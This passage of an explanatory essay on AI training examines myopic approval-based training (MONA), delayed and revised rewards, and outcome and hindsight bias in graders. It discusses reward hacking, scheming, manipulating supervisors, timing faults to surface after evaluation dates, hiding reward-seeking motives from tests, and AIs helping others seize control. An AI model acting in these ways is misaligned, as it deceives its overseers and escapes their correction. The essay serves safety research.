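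For faults of that kind, the choice depends on which error is worse, rewarding work that later fails or reinforcing actions that made a bad outcome look good. No published experiment seems to have compared RLHS and MONA on the same task, so there is little evidence about how often each error occurs.

### Good plans that nobody foresees

MONA also has a drawback that better facts may not remove. In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, its 37th, that top players took for a blunder. After the game they understood that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move in advance, so a program trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. A program trained on the results of games could learn it because it helped to win.

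Go is an unusually favourable case for learning from outcomes, because the rules define winning exactly. When a reward is only a rough stand-in for what people want, they can't always tell whether a strategy that nobody understands is a brilliant discovery or exploits a mistake in the reward. MONA gives up some of the discoveries to avoid the exploits, which is worthwhile only if the exploits would do more harm than the discoveries would do good.

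In 2025 the DeepMind researchers preferred to watch for reward hacking and correct it when it appeared, and did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitors to find them. They argued that training against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because it can select for the failures that the monitor misses.

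The loss of ability could be smaller than move 37 suggests, because approving a step is easier than inventing it. *MONA* includes a proof about an overseer who rates each step by how well an expert would do if the expert took over afterwards. If training finds the best action by that standard, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can copy the expert or choose something better. An agent trained only to imitate the expert lacks the second option.

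Developers can also trade ability against safety by changing the size of each step. A larger step gives the agent more room for a plan the overseer wouldn't have thought of, but it also leaves more room for a hack to fit within a single step. The researchers advise keeping steps well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable damage. This could severely restrict a very capable agent, and nobody yet knows how severely.

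### Whether approval avoids long-term planning

In 2020, Richard Ngo, whose work *MONA* cites, made the more basic objection that judging actions by their predicted consequences makes training much harder and brings no clear gain in safety. A supervisor who approves actions in advance has to understand every method the agent should learn, while one who rewards outcomes needs only to recognize a good result. To train AlphaGo with advance approval, a supervisor would have had to know the value of each move before the program could learn it.

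Ngo also argued that approval in advance rewards long-term planning after all. Let M(s, a) be the approval for taking action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Whatever approvals the supervisor gives, there is a reward for ordinary RL that makes the same actions best:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in s′)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. A supervisor gives an action an approval of 9 because it leads to a situation where the best next action has an approval of 10. The equivalent reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so all of the action's approval comes from the situation it leads to. A system trained on approval therefore benefits from working out where the action leads, just as a system trained on later rewards does.

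A theorem in *MONA* leads to a similar conclusion. If the approval perfectly predicts an optimal agent's future reward, MONA produces a policy that is also optimal under ordinary RL. If the reward is flawed, that policy would exploit the flaw. MONA therefore avoids the hack only when the approval differs from a perfect forecast of the flawed reward. In the gridworld, the approval differed because it came from an agent that pushed in only one box.

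Rohin Shah, later the senior researcher on MONA, agreed that approval in advance can be a serious handicap, that perfect approval can be converted into a perfect reward, and that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking. But people don't give perfect feedback, and Shah argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan the best way to score, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to do so.

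Ngo and Shah discussed an agent that collects berries. If the reward counts berries, seizing power could help the agent collect more. Ngo pointed out that a supervisor who approves any action expected to lead to more berries would also approve of gaining power. Shah replied that the supervisor would see the agent trying to take over the world and disapprove. Ngo did not consider this an advantage of approval, because a supervisor who could notice the attempt could also penalize it with a reward.

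Ngo and Shah came to agree on how they mainly differed. Ngo expected that supervisors of a highly capable agent would have to judge its actions by estimating their consequences. Shah thought that supervisors might have other ways to judge, especially if AI assistance made them more capable than the agent. Shah's defence works best when supervisors can recognize a bad action from the action itself. It is weaker when a harmful plan consists of steps that each look sensible.

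Another dispute was about manipulation of the supervisor. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the supervisor reads the propaganda in advance, is swayed by it, and rewards the opening. Ngo argued that if the prediction is too vague to have this effect, it will usually also be too vague to judge useful long-term plans. Forecasting would then offer no protection against manipulation in the cases where developers most need it.

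Shah suggested that a supervisor could rely less on prediction by watching a whole sequence of actions and its consequences before approving each action separately. Training would still treat every action as a single step. Ngo objected that this would restore the incentive to manipulate the supervisor. If a series of actions misled the supervisor into admiring the final result, the supervisor would approve all of them, and training would reinforce the entire plan. The supervisor would be crediting earlier actions for the outcome, as ordinary RL does automatically.

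Shah conceded that a supervisor who fears manipulation over a certain number of actions should judge sooner than that. Ngo came to see approval after the full sequence of actions as a possible compromise that makes supervision easier but more open to manipulation. For example, a supervisor can judge an email when the agent sends it or wait for the reply. Waiting gives better evidence but also gives the agent a reason to influence the reply.

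MONA's rule against using observed consequences rules out the compromise, and the frozen-model experiment supports Ngo's warning about it. Ngo's claim about manipulation through forecasts remains largely untested, because the overseers in the programming and lending tasks forecast very little and mainly checked the tests and summaries for a few specific faults. In the gridworld, approval was calculated from an ideal agent that could not be persuaded.

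## How far ahead a system trained on later outcomes will look

If a supervisor waits for the reply to an agent's email before grading it, the agent has a day or two to influence that reply. An accounting assistant graded on a firm's results has a year to influence them. Only events within this window can affect the training updates, but the finished system may care about a shorter or longer period.

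### Two meanings of "episode"

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly penalizes a system for ignoring consequences. A consequence falls within this period only if it happens before the training updates and changes them.

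Suppose a coding assistant spends an hour on the order-numbering code, and the developers score its work six months later by how well the shop is running. The intuitive episode lasts an hour, but the incentivized episode lasts six months, because a breakdown in the fifth month lowers the score, and the update then makes the assistant less likely to write that kind of code. The assistant therefore has a reason to care about next month, even though the developers train it on one-hour tasks.

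Treating each next-token prediction a language model makes in training as an episode would be the same mistake on a much smaller scale. Carlsmith points out that, with the usual architecture, training encourages a model to use some of its computation to help predict later tokens too.

The incentivized episode can't extend past the end of training, because no update could respond to anything later. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the episode can last at most six months. Almost six months of consequences can count for work done in January, but less than one month for work done in June.

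Carlsmith deliberately leaves predicted outcomes out of his definition of the incentivized episode. Suppose a judge sees an action at time 1, predicts at time 2 how many gold coins it will have produced by time 5, and updates the system at time 3. If the prediction is perfect, the update is the same as if the judge had waited to count the coins. Carlsmith still ends the incentivized episode before time 5, because the coins themselves had no effect on the update. But he warns that using good predictions is one way to train a system on short episodes and still get one that plans far ahead. MONA's approval works like this, since its incentivized episode is a single step even when the overseer is thinking years ahead.

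A reader of Carlsmith's report objected that the concept is confused, and that some conclusions about goals reaching beyond the episode therefore don't follow. The reader allowed that the correction might be slight if it only replaces "this can't happen, by definition" with an expectation that it will be rare. One of Carlsmith's own examples shows that a definition can't rule out training that favours such goals. A system that wants as many gold coins as possible over all time might collect more of them in ten minutes than a system that cares only about those ten minutes, perhaps because the unlimited goal is simpler and leaves more capacity for finding coins. Training would then favour the unlimited goal, even though nothing after the ten minutes affects the updates. Similarly, a system graded only on events before a certain date may earn the best grades by having aims that reach past that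 date.

### Rewards that developers keep revising

Waiting six months before any training would be slow. Developers could instead give a provisional reward immediately and revise it as news arrives. In the simplest RL methods, the size of an update is proportional to the reward. The developers can therefore make one update with the provisional reward r₀, and later another with the correction r₁ − r₀. Together the updates have the strength

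r₀ + (r₁ − r₀) = r₁

Suppose the order-numbering code earns a reward of 9 on delivery. After a month a maintainer complains, and the developers lower the reward to 7. After eight months the shop stops taking orders, and they lower it to 1. The three updates have strengths of 9, −2 and −6, which add up to 1. In practice their combined effect only approximates that of a single reward of 1, because the model changes between updates and the same correction has a slightly different effect on the changed model. Developers get much the same result if they leave the stored reward alone but penalize that kind of code once they learn of the failure.

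This way of training is attractive because the system always has a usable reward and also learns from long-term results, which should make it better at long-range planning. But unless scores become final at a set date, such as six months, any event before the end of training can change them. A company that keeps retraining its model on live use, as Cursor does, may never stop training, so scores could keep changing for as long as the company keeps its records and applies corrections.

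Open-ended revision also makes some long plans worthwhile that an immediate, final score would not reward. Suppose honest work earns 6. A capable system could instead take actions that earn only 1 at first but have a probability p of giving it control over the revisions, which it would then use to raise its score to 10. The plan is worth

10p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 9p

on average, which beats honest work if p is above about 56%. If the first score were final, the plan would be worth 1 however likely it was to succeed. On the other hand, developers who can revise rewards can also cancel one that a system obtained by tampering. The tampering would have to stay hidden, or the system would have to stay in control, until the revisions stopped.

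It is hard to say what a system would learn from late corrections. It might learn to aim for the final score after all revisions, or for something that tends to produce a good final score, such as shops that keep running. Training would weaken an aim limited to the first score wherever it led the system to behave differently than these longer-term aims would. So even a system that doesn't aim for reward could learn to aim for outcomes months later.

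### Faults that surface after the last grade

If outputs are judged on a fixed date, faults that appear later go unpunished, so training might favour faults that take longer to appear. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* makes a broader argument about rewards that depend only on visible behaviour. It predicts that nearly all the reward functions in the literature would eventually produce an AI that pretends to be cooperative while secretly looking for chances to behave very badly. If a lie lowers the reward only when somebody notices it, training favours both honesty and lies that are harder to notice, and with a fixed evaluation date a lie only has to go unnoticed until then.

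A made-up example shows how far the worry is justified. A coding assistant sometimes writes sound code, which gets a grade of 2. At other times it takes a shortcut, which gets a 3 because the code arrives sooner, minus 5 if a fault appears before the evaluation date. Some shortcuts cause a fault after four months and others after fourteen. Suppose a round of training multiplies the share of each kind of code by e^grade, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

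| Evaluation date | Sound code | Fault after 4 months | Fault after 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| On delivery | 59.5% | 30.3% | 10.1% |
| After 6 months | 85.2% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| After 18 months | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Grading after six months instead of on delivery reduces the share of faulty code from about 40% to 15%. But the share of code with the slower fault rises from 10.1% to 14.5%. The later date doesn't raise this code's score, which is 3 either way. Its share rises because the code with the quicker fault, which competed with it, has almost disappeared.

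Grading at six months is clearly better here than grading on delivery, provided the slower faults do about as much damage as the quicker ones. If each slower fault did eight times as much, the six-month grade would leave the shop slightly worse off. The later date would also help much less if the assistant could choose when a fault appears. For example, it could raise the upper limit on the order number just enough that the shop wouldn't reach it until the fourteenth month. Training would then replace the quick faults with slow ones.

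Slow faults could spread without any planning by the assistant. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how training can make a trait more common even though the reward doesn't target it. The comparison is with widowbirds, whose long tails go together with other traits that help them to leave descendants, although artificially lengthening a bird's tail would not give it more. For a training step, the paper gives

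change in the average trait = Cov(ω, trait)

where ω measures how the step changes the probability of each combination of input and output. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the step mostly reinforces outputs that have the trait. In the example above, let the trait be 1 for code with a fourteen-month fault and 0 for other code. With the six-month grade its average rises from 0.05 to 0.145, so the covariance is about 0.095. With the eighteen-month grade the covariance is about −0.049, and the trait almost disappears.

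*Trait Hitchhiking* recommends that, throughout training, developers monitor traits the reward doesn't target. Those who use delayed grades could record how long faults take to appear, and keep checking a sample of outputs after the evaluation date. If the faults they find begin to cluster just after that date, the grades are probably selecting for outputs whose faults appear late.

### How much a longer window improves the grade

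Moving the evaluation date later also makes the grade more accurate, and Liang and colleagues prove how much accuracy an evaluator can lose by stopping early. Their theory compares the utility that a customer gets from two policies. The true comparison adds up differences in reward indefinitely, while an evaluator with hindsight sees only the first N steps after the conversation. If d(t) is the difference at step t, the evaluator misses

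γᴺ⁺¹ d(N+1) + γᴺ⁺² d(N+2) + …

None of these differences can be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards, r_max − r_min. Putting this largest value in every term gives a geometric series, whose sum is the greatest possible error:

error ≤ γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and rewards run from −1 to 1, a range of 2. The error could be as large as 18 when N is 0, which Liang and colleagues equate with ordinary RLHF. It is at most about 2.19 when N is 20, and about 0.09 when N is 50.

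A second result translates the error into the evaluator's choices. Liang and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring one outcome to another is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in value))

where a higher β means a more reliable evaluator. Take β as 1, and suppose one outcome is truly better by 1. An evaluator who saw everything would prefer it 73% of the time. With 20 steps of hindsight, the guarantee is only that the probability lies between 23% and 96%, so the evaluator might usually choose the worse outcome. With 50 steps it lies between 71% and 75%.

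The bound falls quickly partly because discounting gives distant events almost no weight. If each step is a day and γ is 0.9, a reward or loss after eight months keeps about a hundred-billionth of its value. A 50-day window would then be accurate to within 0.09, even though it missed the day when the shop stopped taking orders. With γ at 0.99, the failure would keep about 9% of its weight, but reducing the possible error to 0.1 would take 756 days. Developers therefore have to decide how much the distant future matters before they can use the formula to calculate how long to wait.

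The bound also assumes that what the evaluator sees during those N steps is accurate. A longer window gives the system more time to influence the customer, the records or the evaluator, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the system has a 2% chance each day of getting an opportunity to raise the grade without helping the customer. The chance of at least one such opportunity in N days is 1 − 0.98ᴺ.

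| Days of hindsight | Largest error from stopping early (γ = 0.9) | Chance of an opening |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.28 | 18% |
| 20 | 2.19 | 33% |
| 50 | 0.09 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 87% |

Lengthening the window from 20 days to 50 reduces error by up to 2.1 points. Lengthening it from 50 to 100 reduces error by less than 0.1 points, while the chance of an opening rises by 23 percentage points. The 2% daily chance of an opening is an invented figure, and a system might not notice an opening or know how to use it. Still, the best window can be shorter than the longest one available, even when waiting has no downside. Carroll and colleagues likewise treat horizon length as something designers might adjust to avoid undesirable influence on people's preferences.

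The RLHS experiments don't show where the best balance lies, because a buyer can learn a television's resolution as soon as it arrives.

### Aims longer or shorter than the window

Whatever window developers choose, a learning method can credit actions for results that fall outside it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike found this in 2020 when they tested simple learners on a prisoner's dilemma. In Carlsmith's version of the game, an agent can either take 1 for itself each day (defect) or give 10 to the next day's agent (cooperate). If yesterday's agent cooperated, today's agent gets 10 for cooperating or 11 for defecting; otherwise it gets 0 or 1. Defecting therefore always earns 1 more that day.

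Carlsmith reports that agents learned to defect under the basic policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, sometimes led to cooperation, even though it ignored future episodes. In the results Carlsmith reprints, three agents learned to defect and two cooperated almost 90% of the time.

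This probably happened because the running estimate mixed up the effects of today's choice with those of yesterday's. The agent received 10 on most days during a spell of cooperation and about 1 during a spell of defection, and the algorithm credited each reward to that day's choice. Cooperation could therefore get the higher estimate even though each time the agent cooperated, it reduced its reward by 1. The starting estimates also mattered, and Carlsmith thinks the researchers set the one for defection low to produce the effect.

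Carlsmith is less sure about methods that reinforce an action by how much its reward exceeds expectations. An agent that doesn't know what its predecessor did might expect a reward of 5 from cooperating. If it cooperates and receives 10, the extra reward could reinforce cooperation, even though the predecessor's choice caused it. Carlsmith advises developers to examine the details of a training process and run experiments before assuming that it gives the system no incentive to look further ahead than they intended.

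These tiny learners received their rewards immediately, so the results are not evidence about delayed grades in language models. They do suggest a risk for an assistant that advises the same firm every week. A good rating in June may result from advice given in March, and a training method that credits the rating to the assistant's June advice could teach it to set up its own later successes. Matching each grade to the advice that led to it would reduce this risk, but the effects of successive advice are hard to separate.

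Selection among whole models, as in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested, can also favor behavior for its effects across episodes, but Carlsmith thinks this pressure may be much weaker than that of the ordinary updates.

A system may also acquire an aim that extends beyond anything in its training. Carlsmith compares this to human evolution, which never selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years ahead, although some people care about those effects. Carlsmith also asks whether longer episodes make such aims more likely. A reward-seeking system trained on month-long episodes has reason to support an attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt would pay off within the month. But training still penalizes a system that gives up reward within the month for the sake of distant galaxies. A system with that aim could avoid the penalty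 by deliberately performing well in training to protect the aim.

Carlsmith thinks longer training episodes somewhat increase the chance that a system will develop aims that extend beyond the episode, mainly because a system with practice in thinking about distant consequences already has many of the habits that such an aim requires. He also suspects that a system trained to care about the next year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes. He admits that he can't justify this suspicion, since five minutes isn't obviously simpler to care about than a month.

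Developers who want long-term results may not be able to wait for them. A company training a model to raise profits over a year can't run many attempts one after another. It could run thousands in parallel, but it would still have to wait a year to learn from them. Carlsmith expects developers to consider rewarding short-term behaviour that seems likely to lead to the long-term result. If this worked as intended, the system would aim for long-term profit, and the end of the episode wouldn't limit how far ahead it looked.

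Delayed grades can reflect harms that such forecasts miss. An evaluator might correctly predict that a model's behaviour will make the company successful in three years, but fail to see that it will also harm other people. The evaluator would then give the same reward to a model that cares about those people and one that doesn't. A grade based on what happened over those three years could differ between the two models, if somebody recorded the harm. Grading on forecasts avoids rewarding influence over later events, but it may be worse at selecting for the right long-term aim.

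Learned aims can also be shorter than the window. Redwood Research describes systems that care only about the reinforcement of a single action. When the whole episode receives one reward at the end, every action in it gets the same reinforcement, so such a system behaves like one that cares about the whole episode. This applies to an undiscounted grade given after six months. If actions receive separate rewards, as they do under MONA, training can favour the narrower aim, which might be safer because a single action is unlikely to be enough to seize power. Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring, since the system might still coordinate its actions. If one action gave it control of the reward system, it could easily reward the earlier actions that helped.

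### Whether models try to please a later grader

A system that cares about its grader's approval has an obvious reason to prepare for a later grade. Højmark and colleagues, who taught copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader, measure this concern by the difference

grader gap = share of outputs with a feature when the grader favours it − share when the grader opposes it

As a check, the measure was applied to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards. That version's average gap on one coding feature was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

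They also tested honesty. The invented documents described tasks that an agent could complete only by secretly breaking a rule. One copy of the model learned that its grader rewarded completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected its honesty much more late in RL training than early on.

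A later grade could therefore keep a model honest for longer, if the model expects the grader to discover any dishonesty and lower the grade. The same model might stop being honest about anything that would come to light only after the evaluation date. Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about the grader's preferences, not about when it gives its grade, but their method could probably be adapted. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that grades become final when the work is delivered and another that graders can revise them for six months, then compare how often each copy hides a fault that would appear in the third month.

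Reward-seeking may not develop in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after RL. The effect did not appear. This was a project for a training course and covered a different model, so it doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it is evidence against assuming that RL always produces reward-seeking. The amount of RL, the tasks or the models' abilities might explain the difference.

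Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for investigating such differences by describing mathematically which pressures make a trait more or less common during RL. According to the framework, more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. Grades based on real outcomes could add a lot of variety, because firms, shops and patients do badly in many different ways. Pleasing the final grader might be one of the few strategies that help in all these settings. However, the prediction is about variety in training, so it gives no reason to expect that a delay before grading would by itself make models seek reward.

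### Rewards from the distant future

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research discussed a more speculative possibility in a February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* If developers can revise rewards years later, so can anyone who has taken control of the training process by then. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from May 2026, discusses systems that seek reward or something close to it, such as being deployed. Many of them would take little to satisfy, so outsiders might be able to use incentives to manipulate them into working against their developers, perhaps without even infiltrating the AI project.

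In an extreme case, a system would help other AIs to take over because it expected them to reward it afterwards. Redwood Research notes that such a system could behave much like one with long-term ambitions of its own. Redwood suggests that developers not store the individual runs of AI monitors, which are models that check other models' work, so that nobody can later train on those runs. Developers lose little, because they can run the monitor again on the same input. Hindsight evaluation requires them to store outputs until the grade is final, but they could delete the outputs then.

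Delayed grades might also weaken Redwood Research's test for reward-seeking, in which developers offer a system control over its own reward. If developers can revise the reward for a year, they can lower it when they notice that the system has set it to the maximum. A reward-seeking system would then do better to hide its motive until the year was over. For the test to reveal that motive, developers would have to convince the system that they would never revise the reward it chose.

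A system may also come to care more about future rewards after training. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, co-written by Mallen, argues that a system could easily drift from seeking reward on its current episode to seeking reward for all copies of itself, because the two motives share most of their structure. Small shifts would barely change what the system does in any one episode, so it would have little reason to resist them. Copies that leave notes for one another could spread the broader motive after most safety tests are over.

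The post predicts that training will work against this wider motive when episodes affect one another. Suppose several copies of a model work on the same software, and each receives a reward for its own part. A copy that neglects its part to help another loses reward, so the updates weaken its concern for other copies or teach it to hide that concern until training ends. This pressure is partly why the post gives 55% odds to systems that care only about the current episode.

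A shared later grade could remove that pressure. If developers reward all the copies according to how well the finished software works after six months, a copy that helps another also raises its own reward. Developers could instead grade each copy's part separately after six months, but they would then have to work out how much each part contributed to the software's success or failure.

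## How knowing the outcome affects the judge

Somebody has to decide how much each copy's part contributed to the software's success or failure after seeing how it turned out. Knowing the outcome gives a judge useful facts, but it can also distort judgment in two ways. Outcome bias means rating a decision as better or worse because of its result, even when luck determined that result, so a judge can end up punishing an AI system for bad luck. Hindsight bias means thinking an outcome was easier to foresee than it was, which can lead a judge to punish the system for missing something nobody could have predicted.

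### Experiments on people

To isolate outcome bias, researchers have to tell the judge everything the decision-maker knew, so that only luck separates a good result from a bad one. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) did this with medical cases. In one, a heart condition keeps a 55-year-old man from working. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated such decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The decision to operate on this man averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when he died.

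Those students saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which probably reduced the effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) showed each of 692 people only one version. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. Most participants thought the outcome should count, so their ratings may reflect a principle more than a mistake. But the 44 people who said it should not count also gave higher ratings when the operation succeeded (1.71) than when it failed (0.96).

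The bias can even lead people to rate the better of two decisions lower. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a collection of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a version in which the fatal operation had a death rate of 2% and the successful one had a death rate of 8%. People rated the decision to perform the safer operation at 0.88 and the decision to perform the riskier one at 1.66.

Baron and Hershey found a similar reversal when they asked students whether they would let a classmate gamble for them. The classmate, who won $20 for drawing a red card, drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a black card but less sense after a red one, which suggested that the unknown deck was a good one. Yet 13 students became more willing to trust the classmate who switched after winning, and only one became less willing. When the classmate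 switched after losing, three students became more willing and 12 became less willing. A developer who keeps whichever model had the better results could make the same mistake.

In the classic 1975 experiments on hindsight bias, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of little-known events, such as a British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some of them which outcome had supposedly occurred. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, the gap was still 9.2 points.

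Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Readers who were told that the British had won thought it mattered more that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Similarly, a judge who knows that an online shop failed may notice one worrying line in a long record of the coding assistant's work and wonder how anyone could have missed it.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a web page that tracks replications of Fischhoff's study, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), involved 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, although an exploratory analysis that combined all the comparisons found a small effect of 0.12.

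### Language models that know the outcome

Language models now do much of the grading in training, and they may not share these human biases. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models how likely certain outcomes were in 90 short scenarios. In one condition, Jhang revealed an outcome in the prompt and told the model to set it aside. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated that outcome slightly less likely than when they had not known it, which is the opposite of hindsight bias. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher. These models seem better than Fischhoff's participants at disregarding an outcome on request, and may even overcorrect. But Jhang tested probability estimates, and a model could estimate a risk fairly and still give a low grade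 to a decision that ended badly.

Judgments of blame may be more vulnerable to hindsight. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) mentions a 2024 experiment by Almeida and colleagues on legal responsibility, in which hindsight affected the language models tested, which are now old, much more than it affected people.

Nakayashiki's own experiment comes closer to testing outcome bias. An agent had to choose between two tools for a recurring task, and a log showed that one had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the main test, the agent chose the more reliable tool, which happened to fail. A language model then wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson, the full log and a report of the failure, then chose a tool for the next run.

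Across 11 models, sessions that read a lesson from a chance failure of the better tool chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for sessions that read an irrelevant note. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, clearly showed the effect, while it was small or absent in the five from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lessons from the worse tool's lucky successes had almost no such effect.

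The rate also fell, from 11.6% to 7.5%, when Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand. A different instruction, allowing the writer to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. The effect was also much weaker when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, avoiding a tool that has just failed is more reasonable, because the failure could indicate a continuing fault.

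No published experiment seems to have tested directly for outcome bias in language models that grade other models' outputs for training. If a grader drew the same conclusions as Nakayashiki's lesson-writers, training would discourage sound choices that happened to fail.

Developers can also withhold later evidence instead of asking a model to ignore it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compares clinical AI systems that received patients' records step by step with systems that received the complete records. Claims unsupported by the evidence available at the time made up 28% of the faults with complete records (1,622 of 5,700) and 15% with step-by-step records (627 of 4,321). Each piece of evidence had a random code, so a system that cited a code from later in the record showed that it was using hindsight. Similarly, a grading system could have the judge record an initial grade from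 the early evidence before seeing the rest.

### Sound decisions and average results

How much these biases matter depends on what the grade is for. If a judge wants to know whether a decision was sound given the information available at the time, and already has all of that information, the outcome adds nothing. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which studies how to measure the quality of language models' decisions, argues that outcomes are a defensible measure only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision-maker has enough information to learn the true probabilities.

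But the judge often doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is then some evidence of a bad decision, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive the judge about what they knew. This matters for AI systems that may hide what they know. Suppose a coding assistant noticed the upper limit on the order number but didn't mention it. A judge who considered only the assistant's stated reasons would think it had done nothing wrong, but the later failure would at least prompt an investigation.

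If the aim is instead to estimate how well a kind of action works on average, outcome grades can help even when individual grades are unfair. Suppose one tool works 90% of the time and another 60%. If each runs once, the better tool comes out ahead only 36% of the time, the worse one comes out ahead 6% of the time, and otherwise they tie. After 100 runs each, the worse tool will almost never be ahead. Reinforcement learning relies on this kind of averaging, so one unlucky grade for a good action does little harm if many similar actions are also graded.

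Averaging breaks down when the worst results are rare. Take an invented action that gains 0.5 every time but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of also losing 1,000. Its average value is

0.5 − (1/1,000) × 1,000 = −0.5

Doing nothing scores 0, so training should discourage the action. But the average grade over 100 cases can't be close to the action's true value. There is about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that none of the cases is a loss, and then every grade is 0.5 and the action looks both good and reliable. If one case is a loss, the average is (50 − 1,000)/100 = −9.5, which is far too low.

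Adding more cases helps slowly. With 1,000 cases, the chance of seeing no loss is still 37%, and it takes about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. The typical error in the average after n cases is about 31.6/√n, so reducing it to 0.25 takes about 16,000 cases. By the time that many cases have been collected, the developer may have released a model that takes the action routinely.

A limited grading scale makes this worse, because more cases then don't help at all. If the lowest possible grade is −10, the action's average grade approaches

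0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × (−10) ≈ 0.49

and training will favour the action however many cases the judge sees. Human ratings have this problem too. In the heart case of Baron and Hershey, the patient's death lowered the average rating of the physician's decision by only 0.9 points on a scale from −3 to 3. That may be too much for a judgment of the physician's reasoning, but it is far too little if the number is supposed to measure the loss of a life.

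A judge who knows the odds can grade the action at −0.5 every time, before any disaster happens. For rare disasters, foresight evaluation can therefore be much better than waiting for results. Simulated hindsight could also work if the designers included the disaster and weighted it correctly, but they would need to know about it and have a reasonable estimate of how often it happens.

### What would have happened otherwise

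Even a judge who sees every consequence doesn't see what would have happened without the output. The effect of an output is

effect = result with the output − result without it

and the judge observes only the result with the output. Suppose good advice adds 2 to a firm's profit in any year. In a boom, profits would have risen by 8 anyway, and in a recession they would have fallen by 4. The good advice is then followed by a rise of 10 in the boom but a fall of 2 in the recession. Worthless advice in the boom is followed by a rise of 8, so a judge who looks only at profits will rate it above good advice in the recession.

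Prevented harm is especially easy to miss. If the coding assistant had made the order number field large enough, the shop would have kept running, and nobody would have had a reason to think about the field. The judge would see a working shop and give the assistant no extra credit for avoiding the failure.

People who learn how the alternative would have turned out can misuse that information too. In another experiment by Baron and Hershey, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated this choice 15.1 on average when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. This is outcome bias, since a fair roulette wheel decided the gamble. But the same information can help estimate the average effect of the choice. The gamble is worth $240 on average, so a judge who saw both results over many cases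 would find that taking the certain $200 cost about $40 on average.

When judges don't know the alternative, they have to guess how much of the result was due to the decision. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants how responsible the decision-maker was for going ahead with the operation. The average rating for the same decision was 6.0 out of 7 when the operation succeeded and 5.5 when it failed. Suppose a judge gives an AI system full credit for successes but only 90% of the blame for failures. A gamble that gains or loses 1 with equal probability has an expected value of 0, but its average grade is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05. Training on these grades would slightly favour pointless risks. Other studies have found that people assign more responsibility for worse accidents, so developers can't assume that the error always goes in this direction.

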